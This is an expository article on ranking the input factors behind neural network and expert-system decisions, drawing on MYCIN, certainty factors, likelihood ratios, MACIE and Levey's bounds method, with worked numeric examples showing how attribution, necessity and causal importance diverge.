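# Explaining a Neural Network's Decisions to Domain Experts by Ranking Input Factors

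## What it means to rank the factors behind a decision

Artificial neural networks are programs that learn from examples how to turn inputs into an output, such as a patient's measurements into a warning or a loan application into a yes or no. Many of the people who act on these outputs are domain experts, such as doctors, engineers and auditors, who know the subject of the decision but not necessarily machine learning. When they receive a network's decision, they usually ask which findings produced it and which of them mattered most. Answering them means ranking the input factors. An input factor is one input variable together with its value in the case at hand, such as "fever present".

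For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine. The intensive-care doctors had to imagine a model warning them that a patient would soon go into cardiac arrest, when they had suspected nothing. Clinicians repeatedly asked which variables were behind the output, so that they could compare it with their own judgement, especially where the two disagreed. One junior clinician said that a bare number is still usable but carries less weight in a decision than a number whose meaning the doctor understands. The sample was small, and the researchers had approached clinicians who already knew such tools. But the wish for explanations is old. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) report that researchers on the earliest diagnostic programs found explanation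 to be the feature clinicians wanted most.

### Explanation facilities, networks and rules

An explanation facility is the part of a decision system that tells the user why the system reached a conclusion. In the 1970s programmers built such facilities into expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues list the questions a user should be able to ask: how the system made a certain decision, how it used a piece of information, why it did not use another, and why it did not reach some other decision. They want the system to answer both in general terms and about a particular consultation.

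MYCIN, an expert system for bacterial infections, stored its knowledge as IF-THEN rules. One of them was: IF the organism is gram-negative and its shape is a coccus, THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. Each test in the IF part is a condition. When knowledge has this form, a system can explain a decision by printing the rule it used.

A neural network has no such rules to print. In a feedforward network, the simplest common type, input values pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every value it receives by a number called the connection's weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum before passing the result on. The units between input and output are called hidden units. The last layer produces a graded score, such as an estimated probability of heart attack, and a threshold turns the score into a decision.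 Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the known answers. What the network has learned is therefore stored in its weights, and no single weight has to correspond to anything a doctor would recognise as a reason.

Researchers have tried to give networks an explanation facility. Pau and Götzsche programmed one that offers "How?" and "Why?" commands and uses a numerical degree of explanation calculated inside the network. Others have worked on rule extraction, deriving IF-THEN rules or a decision tree that reproduces a trained network's behaviour. Towell and Shavlik did this for problems from molecular biology and described the resulting rules as "expert-comprehensible". *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) traces the field back to 1988 and counts 81 distinct methods.

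### A unit with four findings

Take a single unit that decides whether to refer a patient to a specialist. Its inputs are four findings, a, b, c and d, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and it refers the patient when

5a + 3b + 2c + 1d ≥ 6.

The left-hand side is the score and 6 is the threshold. There are no hidden units, so a reader can check every step by hand, which nobody can do for a network with thousands of weights. The patient in case A has all four findings and scores 11. The patient in case B has only a and b and scores 8. The unit refers both patients because both scores are above 6.

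Researchers usually judge extracted rules by their fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules give the same answer as the network. Suppose someone summarises the same unit in one rule: IF a is present THEN refer, and otherwise do not. The four findings can combine in sixteen ways, and the rule agrees with the unit on fourteen of them. It fails for a patient with a alone, whose score of 5 is too low for referral, and for a patient with b, c and d but not a, whose score of 6 is just enough. If all sixteen combinations were equally common, the fidelity would be 87.5 per cent.

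That figure is respectable, even though the rule is false as a general statement about the unit. Some stricter methods look for maximally general rules, which hold for every patient who meets their conditions and would stop holding if any condition were removed. Fidelity also differs from accuracy, because it measures how closely the rule matches the unit's decisions, not whether those decisions are right for the patient. If the unit refers healthy people, a rule with perfect fidelity will refer them too.

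### One case or the whole model

An explanation can be local, accounting for the decision in one case, or global, describing how the model behaves in general. For the referral unit, the global order follows directly from the weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1, because all four findings take the same two values. The local list for case B contains only a and b, because c and d are absent and add nothing to the score.

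The global order is less settled with real models. In a report from an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator, Alattal and colleagues trained three models to predict heart attacks from synthetic records of 10,000 patients and showed the group the five most important variables in each. Logistic regression, which fits one weight per input, put a history of angina first, then atrial fibrillation, rheumatoid arthritis, chronic kidney disease and living in the North East. The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, put age first, then angina, weight and two measures of blood pressure. The neural network put angina first, then age, atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and smoking. The regulators in the group concluded that developers should assess several models before choosing one. However, some of the disagreement between the rankings may arise because the researchers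 used a different measure of importance for each model.

A different difficulty with local lists is that an explanation can be sound even when the decision it explains is wrong. The neural network wrongly put one of the patients in the high-risk group with 97 per cent confidence. The local explanation listed an age above 75, atrial fibrillation, kidney disease, a stroke and a weight above 91.8 kilograms. A doctor would accept all of these as risk factors, so the list did not reveal the error.

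The clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed expected to see which variables matter both for the individual patient and for the population. Of the 81 rule-extraction methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted, 78 describe the whole network and only three explain a single decision.

### Three meanings of "mattered most"

Someone who ranks factor A above factor B may mean that A moved the score further, that the decision depended on A in a way it did not depend on B, or that changing A in the patient would affect the patient's outcome more than changing B would. The everyday phrase "important factors" covers all of these meanings, and people who make ranked lists rarely state which one they intend.

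**Moving the score.** In case B, a contributes 5 of the 8 points and b contributes 3. These numbers are called attributions, and each represents an input factor's share in the score or the decision. They are easy to calculate here because each finding adds its weight regardless of the others. When findings interact, researchers have to choose a rule for dividing the credit, and different rules can produce different rankings.

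American credit law requires a ranking in this sense. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* section, a credit bureau that supplies a consumer's score on request must also list the key factors that lowered it, normally four at most, in order of importance "based on their effect on the credit score". The section also prescribes a notice for home loan applicants that distinguishes the score from the lending decision. It tells them that the bureau plays no part in the decision and cannot give specific reasons for it.

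*An Interventional Approach to Real-Time Disaster Assessment via Causal Attribution* (2025), which describes a tool for judging disaster damage county by county, defines a feature as **necessary** for an output if changing its value, while the other features stay fixed, leads to a different prediction. Applying this test to case B takes two lines of arithmetic.

| Findings present | Score | Decision |
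|---|---|---|
| a and b | 8 | refer |
| b only (a removed) | 3 | do not refer |
| a only (b removed) | 5 | do not refer |

Finding a clearly adds more to the score than b, but the two are equally necessary to the decision because removing either one reverses it. The score of 8 exceeds the threshold by 2, so removing any finding that contributes more than 2 points drops the score below the threshold, whether the finding contributes 3 points or 5. Without b, the unit would not have referred this patient, but a doctor who reads "a first, then b" might reasonably mistake b for a supporting detail.

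The gap can be much wider than in case B. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) construct a system with three yes-or-no inputs, x, y and z, and the score x + y + 10xz + 10yz. The decision is "yes" when the score is at least 1. With all three inputs present, the score is 22. Without z it drops to 2, but the decision is still "yes". In this system z can never affect the decision, because it adds points only when x or y is present, and either of those is enough to reach the threshold. SHAP, a popular method that averages each factor's effect on the score over every order in which the factors could be added, nevertheless attributes 10 points to z and 6 each to x and y, so a ranking by score puts z first. The example is artificial, but they also report similar gaps in case studies with real business data.

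Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose explaining a decision by a set of inputs that reverses it when all of them are changed, but not when only some are. Case B has two such explanations, a alone and b alone. The system with x, y and z has just one, x and y together. Fernández-Loría and colleagues list three for a loan applicant whom a credit model turned down. The refusal would have been reversed by any one of a loan amount no higher than average, an income no lower than average, or an average credit score (which the model receives as two inputs, the ends of a range). In the attributions for the same applicant, the loan amount adds about 2.5 per cent to the estimated probability of default. The applicant cannot tell from that figure alone whether a smaller loan would have been approved.

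How much a decision needs a factor depends on the value used to replace that factor. In the referral unit, a finding is either present or absent, so the choice is obvious. An income can't simply be removed, so the loan example uses the average instead. That may satisfy a manager who wants to know why the system refused the loan. An applicant who wants to know what to change may learn more from a comparison with similar people whose applications succeeded, which may give a different answer.

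European law has moved some way towards this meaning. In Austria, a mobile telephone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer is entitled to learn which personal data the assessment used and how it used them. The Court added that handing over the algorithm would not be enough, and that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a variation in the data would have led to a different result. This wording does not create a duty to show what the decision needed.

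**Changing the outcome in the world.** Suppose that a is a fever. A tablet that lowers the temperature would take the patient in case B from a score of 8 to a score of 3, and the unit would no longer refer the patient, but the cause of the fever would remain. The other two meanings concern the system, and anyone with access to it can test them by altering inputs and watching the output. A treatment's effect on the patient depends on how the illness produces the findings, and the unit contains no information about that.

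This confusion is common in published papers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) quotes applied papers that treat an attribution as proof that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon, and objects that no standard method supports this without strong assumptions about how the data arose. *FADO* (2026) proposes a causal ranking to use alongside the usual kind, because an ordinary attribution shows which features a model relies on for its predictions, while a causal one shows which features to intervene on. Even a factor that the decision clearly needed may be impossible to act on. In the workshops that Alattal and colleagues describe, one explanation moved a high-risk patient into the low-risk group by removing angina, type 2 diabetes and, in theory, a number of years of age.

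## How expert systems ordered the reasons for a conclusion

Specialists had already written an expert system's reasons as rules, so its explanation facility only had to find the rules that applied to the patient and present them in some order. MYCIN presented them in the order of its reasoning. Other systems chose what to show based on how much the user already knew, or gave each finding a weight that a doctor could compare with the rest.

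### WHY and HOW

MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected every rule that could conclude something about its identity and tested each rule's conditions. If a condition depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a new goal, and the program either tried further rules or asked the doctor. It recorded every goal in a history tree, along with the rules it had tried for that goal and why any had failed.

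During a consultation the doctor could type WHY to move up the tree, from a question to the rule that needed the answer and the goal that rule served, or HOW to move down from a conclusion to whatever had established it. In a session reproduced by Scott and colleagues, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It then prints the rule it is trying, which has three conditions already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) and one still open (the patient caught the infection outside hospital). If the fourth condition also holds, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that normally live in the body. When the doctor types WHY again,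 the program moves up a level and replies that the category helps to determine the organism's identity.

The doctor then asks HOW the program reached its conclusion about oxygen. MYCIN cites a single rule, which assigned 0.8 to an organism that can live with or without oxygen and 0.2 to one that cannot tolerate it. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

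After the consultation, the doctor could also ask MYCIN why it had not reached a particular conclusion, or how it had used a single finding. When the doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program cited the one rule that could have led to that identification and reported that the rule had failed because it required a round organism and this one was a rod. When the doctor asked how it had used the organism's response to oxygen, it listed three rules that had used the finding, five that had failed because of it, and nine more that would have used it but had not succeeded. This list was the closest MYCIN came to an explanation by input factor, but it did not add up how much the finding had contributed overall. A finding that appears in three successful rules may have contributed a great deal or almost nothing.

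### Certainty factors

MYCIN gave each rule a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that expressed how strongly the rule's conditions supported its conclusion. Negative numbers counted against the conclusion. When the conditions were uncertain, the program multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of the least certain condition. For example, a rule with a factor of 0.8 whose least certain condition had a certainty of 0.7 contributed 0.56. If the least certain condition had a certainty of 0.2 or below, the program ignored the rule.

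Often two rules supported the same conclusion. If their contributions were X and Y, both positive, MYCIN combined them as

X + Y(1 − X).

Combining 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The second piece of evidence closes 40 per cent of the gap between 0.6 and certainty. The opposite order gives the same total, 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76.

The order does affect how much each piece of evidence appears to add. When a doctor asked how MYCIN knew that an organism was *E. coli*, the program printed three rules, each with the total certainty reached at that point. It also printed an earlier answer in which the doctor had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3. If that answer entered the total first, as the question numbers suggest, the formula gives the strength of each item on its own.

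| Evidence, in order of arrival | Running total | Rise in the total | Strength on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rule 21 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Rule 84 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Rule 3 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

The doctor's own answer raised the total most, but Rule 3 was the strongest reason. Rule 3 added less because it was applied last, when the total was already closer to 1. MYCIN printed only the running totals, so a doctor who wanted the reasons in order of strength had to work backwards through the formula. The program did print a ranking of its conclusions, listing *E. coli* at 0.74, bacteroides at 0.7, klebsiella at 0.4 and so on down to salmonella at 0.02.

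*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN project, describes several weaknesses of these numbers. Totals approach 1 quickly even when the individual rules are weak. Ten rules of 0.2 each combine to 0.89, more than a single rule of 0.8. Conflicting evidence caused another problem, because the first version of the program simply subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring the total to 0.999, and then one contrary rule of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, just low enough for MYCIN to ignore the conclusion. A new formula, used from about 1977, left about 0.99 in the same situation, so the same contrary rule hardly mattered.

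A certainty factor could also reflect the danger of an infection as well as the evidence for it. One rule suggested treating burn patients for *Pseudomonas*, although several other organisms can infect burns. *Pseudomonas* is aggressive, often fatal and resistant to most common antibiotics, so the rule writers gave it extra weight to ensure the program considered it. A doctor who reads this certainty factor as the probability of infection will overestimate how likely *Pseudomonas* is, although treating for it may still be right.

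In 1979 two members of the project, William Clancey and Greg Cooper, tested how precise the certainty factors had to be by rerunning ten meningitis cases with every factor rounded to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the program listed the same organisms in seven cases and recommended the same treatment in all ten. With steps of a third, the list of organisms changed in five cases but the treatment changed in only one. The treatments changed less partly because a single drug often covers many organisms. This stability is reassuring about the treatments, but it also means that good treatments are no evidence that a reason rated 0.6 should rank above one rated 0.5.

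### What the order of the conditions meant

A certainty factor applies to a whole rule, so it cannot show which of the rule's conditions matters most. The printed order of the conditions does not show this either, though it might seem to. Clancey learned what the order meant when he built GUIDON, a program intended to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes how the rules turned out to depend on knowledge that nobody had written into them.

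One MYCIN rule has five conditions, in this order: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, there is some evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). MYCIN tested the conditions from first to last, so their order determined what it investigated first and which questions it asked the doctor, though the order did not affect the rule's logical meaning.

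The first three conditions set the context by making the program establish the kind of infection before it looked for particular organisms. This is a sensible diagnostic plan, but no rule states it. The age condition keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The rule's medical point is in the last condition, which Clancey calls the key factor. A reader who took the printed order as an order of importance would have ranked that factor last.

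When Clancey removed the context and the screens, the vast majority of the rules had only one condition left. Where more than one remained, the extra conditions restricted the key factor, often for a causal reason. For example, a rash of tiny red spots suggests *Neisseria*, but the rule also requires that the patient does not have leukaemia, because leukaemia could have caused the rash. The rule lists both conditions but leaves out this causal explanation, which is the only reason it mentions leukaemia.

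A rule could also leave out the cause that connects its IF to its THEN. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight does not mention that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Someone who knows this also knows when to break the rule, since a child with a life-threatening infection may need the drug anyway.

The order of the rules, unlike the order of the conditions within each rule, had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried the rules by number, and they were numbered in the order they had been entered. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, that was an accident of the numbering, but establishing that a patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial was planned. A doctor watching the questions appear could not tell which parts of the order were deliberate.

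Recovering the missing knowledge was slow. Clancey's group needed many hours with the people who had written the original rules to reorganise them as NEOMYCIN, a successor that stored its strategy explicitly. Even then, doctors often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct. Clancey suggests that experts do not normally go through the intermediate steps, because these stay the same from patient to patient.

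Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, a review of such systems, draws the general lesson that "shallow rules give shallow explanations." He distinguishes three types of explanation, which are a trace of the rules, an account of the strategy, and a justification based on causes. MYCIN's explanation facility supplied the trace. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, point out that a trace becomes hard to follow as a coherent argument once it runs through many rules.

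### Choosing what to tell a particular user

In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe describe a prototype that encoded causal knowledge. It stored medical concepts as a network of linked statements and labelled each link by type, so that the program could distinguish a cause leading to its effect from an effect serving as evidence for its cause. The person who entered each concept also scored it for complexity and importance.

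Their main example is a chain of causes that runs from overactive parathyroid glands to kidney stones. The user rates their expertise from 1 to 10, and the program mentions every concept whose complexity lies between that rating and a limit two points higher. It always mentions the two ends of the chain and any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's expertise. If the user asks for more detail, the upper limit rises by another two points.

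| Step in the chain | Complexity | Importance | Shown at expertise 3 | Shown at expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | yes | yes |
| More cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | no | no |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | no | yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | no | yes |
| Too much calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | yes | yes |
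| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | no | yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | no | no |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes | yes |

The user at level 3 learns that the glands raise the calcium in the blood and that this causes the stones. The user at level 6 gets a longer chain. Calcium in the blood has a complexity score that marks it as too elementary for that user, but it stays in because its importance, 8, is two points above the user's level. Without it, the explanation would lose the step that the rest depends on.

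These scores are a sensible way to decide what to leave out, but they do not rank the evidence about a particular patient. The importance of calcium in the blood is 8 in every case, however strongly it supports the conclusion. Someone also chooses each score by judgement when adding the concept to the network, and Wallis and Shortliffe hoped that later systems would calculate the scores instead. The links depend on their author's judgement too. For example, the kidney-stone chain leaves out that parathyroid hormone also makes the kidneys retain calcium, which works in the opposite direction. Wallis and Shortliffe illustrate the method with sample dialogues and do not report a trial with doctors.

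Labelling the links helped the program explain evidence. Suppose a doctor asks why bilirubin, a yellow pigment, in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The prototype answers by reasoning from the breakdown to the bilirubin. The breakdown almost always releases bilirubin into the fluid. The inference from bilirubin to the breakdown is weaker, because bilirubin can also appear when the mother's blood enters the fluid after an injury or an earlier needle test.

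A finding can therefore be a nearly certain effect of a disease and still be modest evidence for it. CADUCEUS, another medical program of the period, stored one number for how strongly a finding suggests a disease and another for how often the disease produces the finding. Sorting findings by the first number can give quite a different order from sorting them by the second.

### Weights of evidence

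Bayes' theorem connects the two quantities if we know how common the disease is and how often the finding occurs without it. Wallis and Shortliffe thought such figures were usually unavailable in medicine and preferred to ask an expert for the strength of the inference. Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones instead built scoring systems on the theorem. In *Taking a calculated risk*, Spiegelhalter, Crean and colleagues used 14 simple questions to assess the chance that a patient with indigestion has an ulcer. In *Making better decisions*, Seymour, Green and Vaz (1990) applied the same approach to elderly patients at risk of breathing complications after surgery.

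The basic unit is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a finding occurs in people with the disease and in people without it. If 60 per cent of ulcer patients have pain at night, compared with 10 per cent of other patients, the ratio for night pain is 6. A ratio above 1 supports the diagnosis and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The calculation starts with the odds of the disease before any findings are known and multiplies them by each ratio in turn.

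Suppose that one patient in five with indigestion has an ulcer, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. This patient has night pain (ratio 6), feels better after eating (3) and is under 30 (0.5). These ratios are invented for the arithmetic:

0.25 × 6 × 3 × 0.5 = 2.25.

Odds of 2.25 correspond to a probability of 2.25 / (1 + 2.25), or about 69 per cent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the logarithm of a finding's likelihood ratio is its weight of evidence.

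| | Likelihood ratio | Weight (natural logarithm) | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | | −1.39 | 0.25 |
| Night pain | 6 | +1.79 | 1.50 |
| Better after eating | 3 | +1.10 | 4.50 |
| Under 30 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 2.25 |

The weights add up to 0.81, the logarithm of 2.25. They give the doctor a ranked list of reasons, with night pain first, relief after eating second and the patient's age counting against the conclusion. Each weight stays the same whatever the other findings are, so the order in which the findings arrive does not affect it, whereas in MYCIN the amount each finding adds to the running total depends on that order.

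Like the referral unit, this system adds up numbers and compares the sum with a threshold, and its ranking has the same limitation. If the doctor orders a test whenever the probability exceeds 50 per cent, both favourable findings are necessary. Without any information about night pain the probability would be 27 per cent, and without any information about eating it would be 43 per cent. Knowing that the patient has no night pain would lower the probability further, to 14 per cent, because absence has its own ratio, 40 per cent divided by 90 per cent, or 0.44. An absent finding can be a reason in its own right in this system, whereas in the referral unit it contributed nothing.

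### When two findings overlap

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent both among patients who have the disease and among patients who do not. Among ulcer patients, for example, those with night pain must be no more likely than the others to feel better after eating. This assumption often fails because findings caused by the same process in the body tend to occur together.

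Suppose night pain and relief after eating overlap, so that having both is only 9 times as common with an ulcer as without one, instead of the 18 times that independence would imply. The correct odds are then 0.25 × 9 × 0.5 = 1.125, a probability of 53 per cent. The simple calculation gave 69 per cent because it counted some of the evidence twice.

The ranking also depends on which finding the doctor hears about first. If it is the night pain, that has a ratio of 6, and relief after eating then contributes a ratio of only 9 / 6 = 1.5. If it is the relief after eating, that has a ratio of 3, and night pain contributes another 9 / 3 = 3. For the same patient, night pain has more than four times the weight of the other finding in the first order and equal weight in the second. Logistic regression, which fits all the weights together, can largely correct the total, but the shared evidence still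 has to be divided between the two findings somehow.

Members of the MYCIN project argued about this in 1976, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reproduces the argument from their electronic messages. Victor Yu, the doctor writing the meningitis rules, had given many small findings separate rules with factors such as 0.05 or 0.1 and let them accumulate. Clancey objected that six findings might add up to a conclusion even when a doctor would find the combination nonsensical. He wanted related findings in a single rule so that an expert would have to judge them together. Yu believed that his findings were independent, and he expected joint rules to become so numerous that nobody could be sure they covered every case. Both had a point, since the additive method is practical because it ignores combinations but goes wrong where they matter.

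An expert could at least settle such a question for a single rule. Adams (1976) notes in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that the strengths of MYCIN's rules were judgements by expert physicians. A colleague who doubted a strength of 0.3 could ask the physician who assigned it for the reason, though the physician sometimes struggled to give one. Likelihood ratios can come from patient records, but people choose the findings, and each ratio belongs to a named finding. The arrows in Wallis and Shortliffe's network pointed from cause to effect because a person had drawn them that way.

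Nobody chooses the connection strengths in a trained network, and no label distinguishes a cause from a symptom. Gallant's MACIE, an early expert system built on a neural network, therefore had to derive its reasons from the weights.

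## Ranking the inputs of a neural network directly

MACIE stored its knowledge as a table of whole numbers, with one row for each conclusion and one column for each input. A learning program produced the numbers from examples, so nobody had to write rules. When a user asked for a justification, MACIE printed an IF-THEN rule. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, found this amusing because the knowledge base contained no rules.

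### Turning weights into a rule

In MACIE a true input has the value 1, a false input −1 and an unknown input 0. Gallant's patent on the system, *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, describes a test the program runs while some inputs are still unknown. The program multiplies each known value by its weight and adds the products to the row's constant. It then adds up the absolute values of the unknown inputs' weights. If the first total is larger in absolute value than the second, no further answers can change its sign, so the program records the conclusion as true or false. Otherwise it picks the conclusion that looks closest to being settled and asks about the unknown input whose weight in that row is largest.

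The same test can explain a finished decision if the program treats some of the known inputs as unknown. Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas (2001) describe this in *An Efficient Hybrid Rule Based Inference Engine with Explanation Capability* for neurules, their own cross between a rule and a single network unit. Their program keeps only the inputs that pushed towards the decision, then drops those the decision can do without, starting with the smallest weights. It would get the same rule by starting with the largest weight and adding inputs until the inputs left out could not overturn the decision.

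The findings a, b, c and d have weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1. In case A, the patient has all four findings and scores 11, which is above the threshold of 6.

| Conditions in the rule | Lowest possible score | Is referral certain? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no |
| a | 5 | no |
| a and b | 8 | yes |

The rule is therefore IF a and b are present THEN refer. Neither condition can be removed, because without b the score could be as low as 5 and without a it could be as low as 3.

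For a single threshold unit, the procedure always gives a rule with no removable condition. A finding's swing is the amount the score could fall if that finding became unknown. In case A, each finding's swing equals its weight. The slack is the distance between the score and the threshold, here 11 − 6 = 5. A rule is valid as long as the swings of the findings it omits add up to no more than the slack. The procedure adds findings from the largest swing to the smallest and stops as soon as the rule is valid. The last finding added is necessary, because the omitted swings exceeded the slack until it was added. Every earlier finding has a swing at least as large, so removing any one of them would also make the rule invalid.

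More than one rule can be proved for the same case. In case A, a with c guarantees a score of 7 and a with d guarantees 6, and both scores are enough for referral. The procedure chose b only because it has a larger weight than c or d. A doctor who reads "a and b" and infers that c was irrelevant will have misunderstood the unit.

A large weight does not guarantee a place in the rule either. Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas use a fictional disease that a unit diagnoses when its total is positive. The constant is −0.4, and the weights are 3.6 for hair loss, 3.6 for swollen feet and −0.8 for red ears. A patient has hair loss but neither of the other symptoms, so the total is

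−0.4 + 3.6 − 3.6 + 0.8 = 0.4.

The program explains the diagnosis with the rule "IF hair loss is true and red ears is false." The rule omits swollen feet because their absence counted against the disease. Red ears have less than a quarter of the weight, but the two large weights cancel out, so the absence of red ears decides the diagnosis. Without that condition, the total could be as low as −1.2.

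### Reasons for one diagnosis over another

A network that chooses among several diagnoses usually has one output for each and picks the diagnosis whose output has the highest total. A small example in Gallant's 1987 paper has three diagnoses and three inputs. V2 is known to be true, but the values of V1 and V3 are not yet known.

| Diagnosis | Constant | Weight of V1 | Weight of V2 | Weight of V3 | Total so far |
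|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 leads G2 by 7 points. V1's weights for these two diagnoses are 3 and 2, so it can change that lead by only 1 point. V3 can also change it by only 1, so the program can rule out G2. G3 leads G1 by just 3 points, and V3 could change that lead by 9, so the program requests the value of V3 next.

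V3 has the largest weight in every row, but it barely separates G3 from G2 because it affects both almost equally. V2 is the best reason among the inputs for preferring G3 to G2, because its weights for the two differ by 4. Between G3 and G1, the difference is only 1. A ranked list of reasons for G3 is therefore incomplete unless it includes the alternative, since a doctor who suspects G1 needs a different list from one who suspects G2.

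Gallant's main example is an imaginary plant that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons, with eight unreliable instruments and eight possible faults. He expected a hydrogen fault at one inspection in 50, but he considered detecting it 20 times as important as detecting normal operation, so hydrogen faults made up 20 of every 78 training examples. The weights therefore reflect this precaution as well as the evidence from the instruments, and the two cannot be separated in a rule derived from the weights. MYCIN's certainty factor for *Pseudomonas* similarly reflected the danger of the infection.

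### What hidden units do to the proof

When a network has hidden units, a program can explain the output in terms of those units and then explain each unit in terms of the inputs. Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas report that, because of these intermediate units, Gallant's system produces more explanation rules than theirs for the same conclusions. They expect users to find the extra rules confusing, but their experiments counted questions and calculations and did not involve users.

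A chain of rules can also contain a condition that does not affect the decision. Suppose a network has two inputs, fever and rash, and two hidden units. The first hidden unit switches on when the patient has both, and the second when the patient has a fever without a rash. The network refers the patient if either unit is on.

A patient with a fever and a rash switches on the first unit. The rule for the output is IF the first unit is on THEN refer, and the rule for the first unit is IF fever and rash THEN on. Neither rule has a condition that can be removed. Combining them gives IF fever and rash THEN refer, and the rash can be removed from this rule because, without it, the first unit would switch off but the second would switch on, and the patient would still be referred.

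The proof for a single unit assumes that the effect of omitting several inputs is the sum of their separate swings. Hidden units break this assumption because they share inputs, and a change that switches one off may switch another on.

### Explaining a decision with bounds

*Neural network having expert system functionality*, Levey's patent from the early 1990s, extends the idea of a settled decision to networks with hidden layers and graded outputs. For every unknown input, the program assumes a lowest and a highest possible value. From these it calculates the lowest and highest total that each hidden unit could receive, applies the activation function to both, and passes the results to the next layer. This produces a lower and an upper bound on the output score. A positive decision is tentative until the lower bound is above the threshold. The missing information can then no longer reverse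 the decision, and Levey calls it a conclusion.

To explain a positive conclusion, the program treats one known input at a time as unknown and measures how far the lower bound falls. This drop is the input's contribution. The program rescales the contributions so that the largest is 100 and lists them in order. For case A, the scores would be 100 for a, 60 for b, 40 for c and 20 for d.

The program then looks for a smaller set of inputs that is sufficient for the conclusion. It treats the smallest contributor as unknown, then the next smallest as well, and continues until the conclusion fails. It restores the input that caused the failure and reports that input and all the larger contributors as the "minimal premises". In case A, the conclusion still holds when d and c are unknown but fails when b is too, so the minimal premises are a and b, the same set as before.

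Levey demonstrates the method on a personal loan application. The network has 13 inputs, three hidden units and one output, and was trained on earlier applicants whose repayment record was known. Two of the applicant's 13 values were missing, but the program could still conclude that the loan should be approved, and the applicant did repay it. The program reported a "certainty" of 100 per cent, which means only that the missing values could not change the answer, and a "decisiveness" of 13.4 per cent, which measures how far the score was from the threshold. A loan officer who reads the certainty as the chance of repayment will be misled.

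The program gives two explanations for this applicant that rank the inputs differently. The first, based on the bounds, ranks the number of payments currently 30 days overdue and the number of credit inquiries highest. Its minimal premises contain every known input except the length of the credit history. The second measures how much the actual score changes when an input becomes unknown. It ranks new accounts first, followed by three measures of overdue payments, and lists the length of the credit history as the only significant factor against approval.

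The difference comes partly from how each explanation treats an unknown input. The bounds allow it to take the worst value in its range, but the second explanation replaces it with a default, typically the average. An input may therefore rank high in the first list because an extreme value could make the score much worse, even if this applicant's value is close to average and has hardly affected the score.

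The ranking by bounds can also put an unnecessary factor first. Suppose a hidden unit switches on when a patient has a cough or a wheeze and then adds 5 points to the score. Fatigue adds 2 points directly, and the threshold is 3. A patient with all three findings scores 7.

| Treated as unknown | Lowest possible score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Cough | 7 | 0 |
| Wheeze | 7 | 0 |
| Fatigue | 5 | 2 |

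The cough and the wheeze each contribute nothing because either one keeps the hidden unit on without the other. Fatigue therefore tops the list, although it can never affect the decision in this network, because its 2 points are not enough without the hidden unit, whose 5 points are enough on their own. The search for minimal premises also wrongly includes fatigue. The program drops the cough, cannot then drop the wheeze, and stops with wheeze and fatigue, although the wheeze alone is sufficient.

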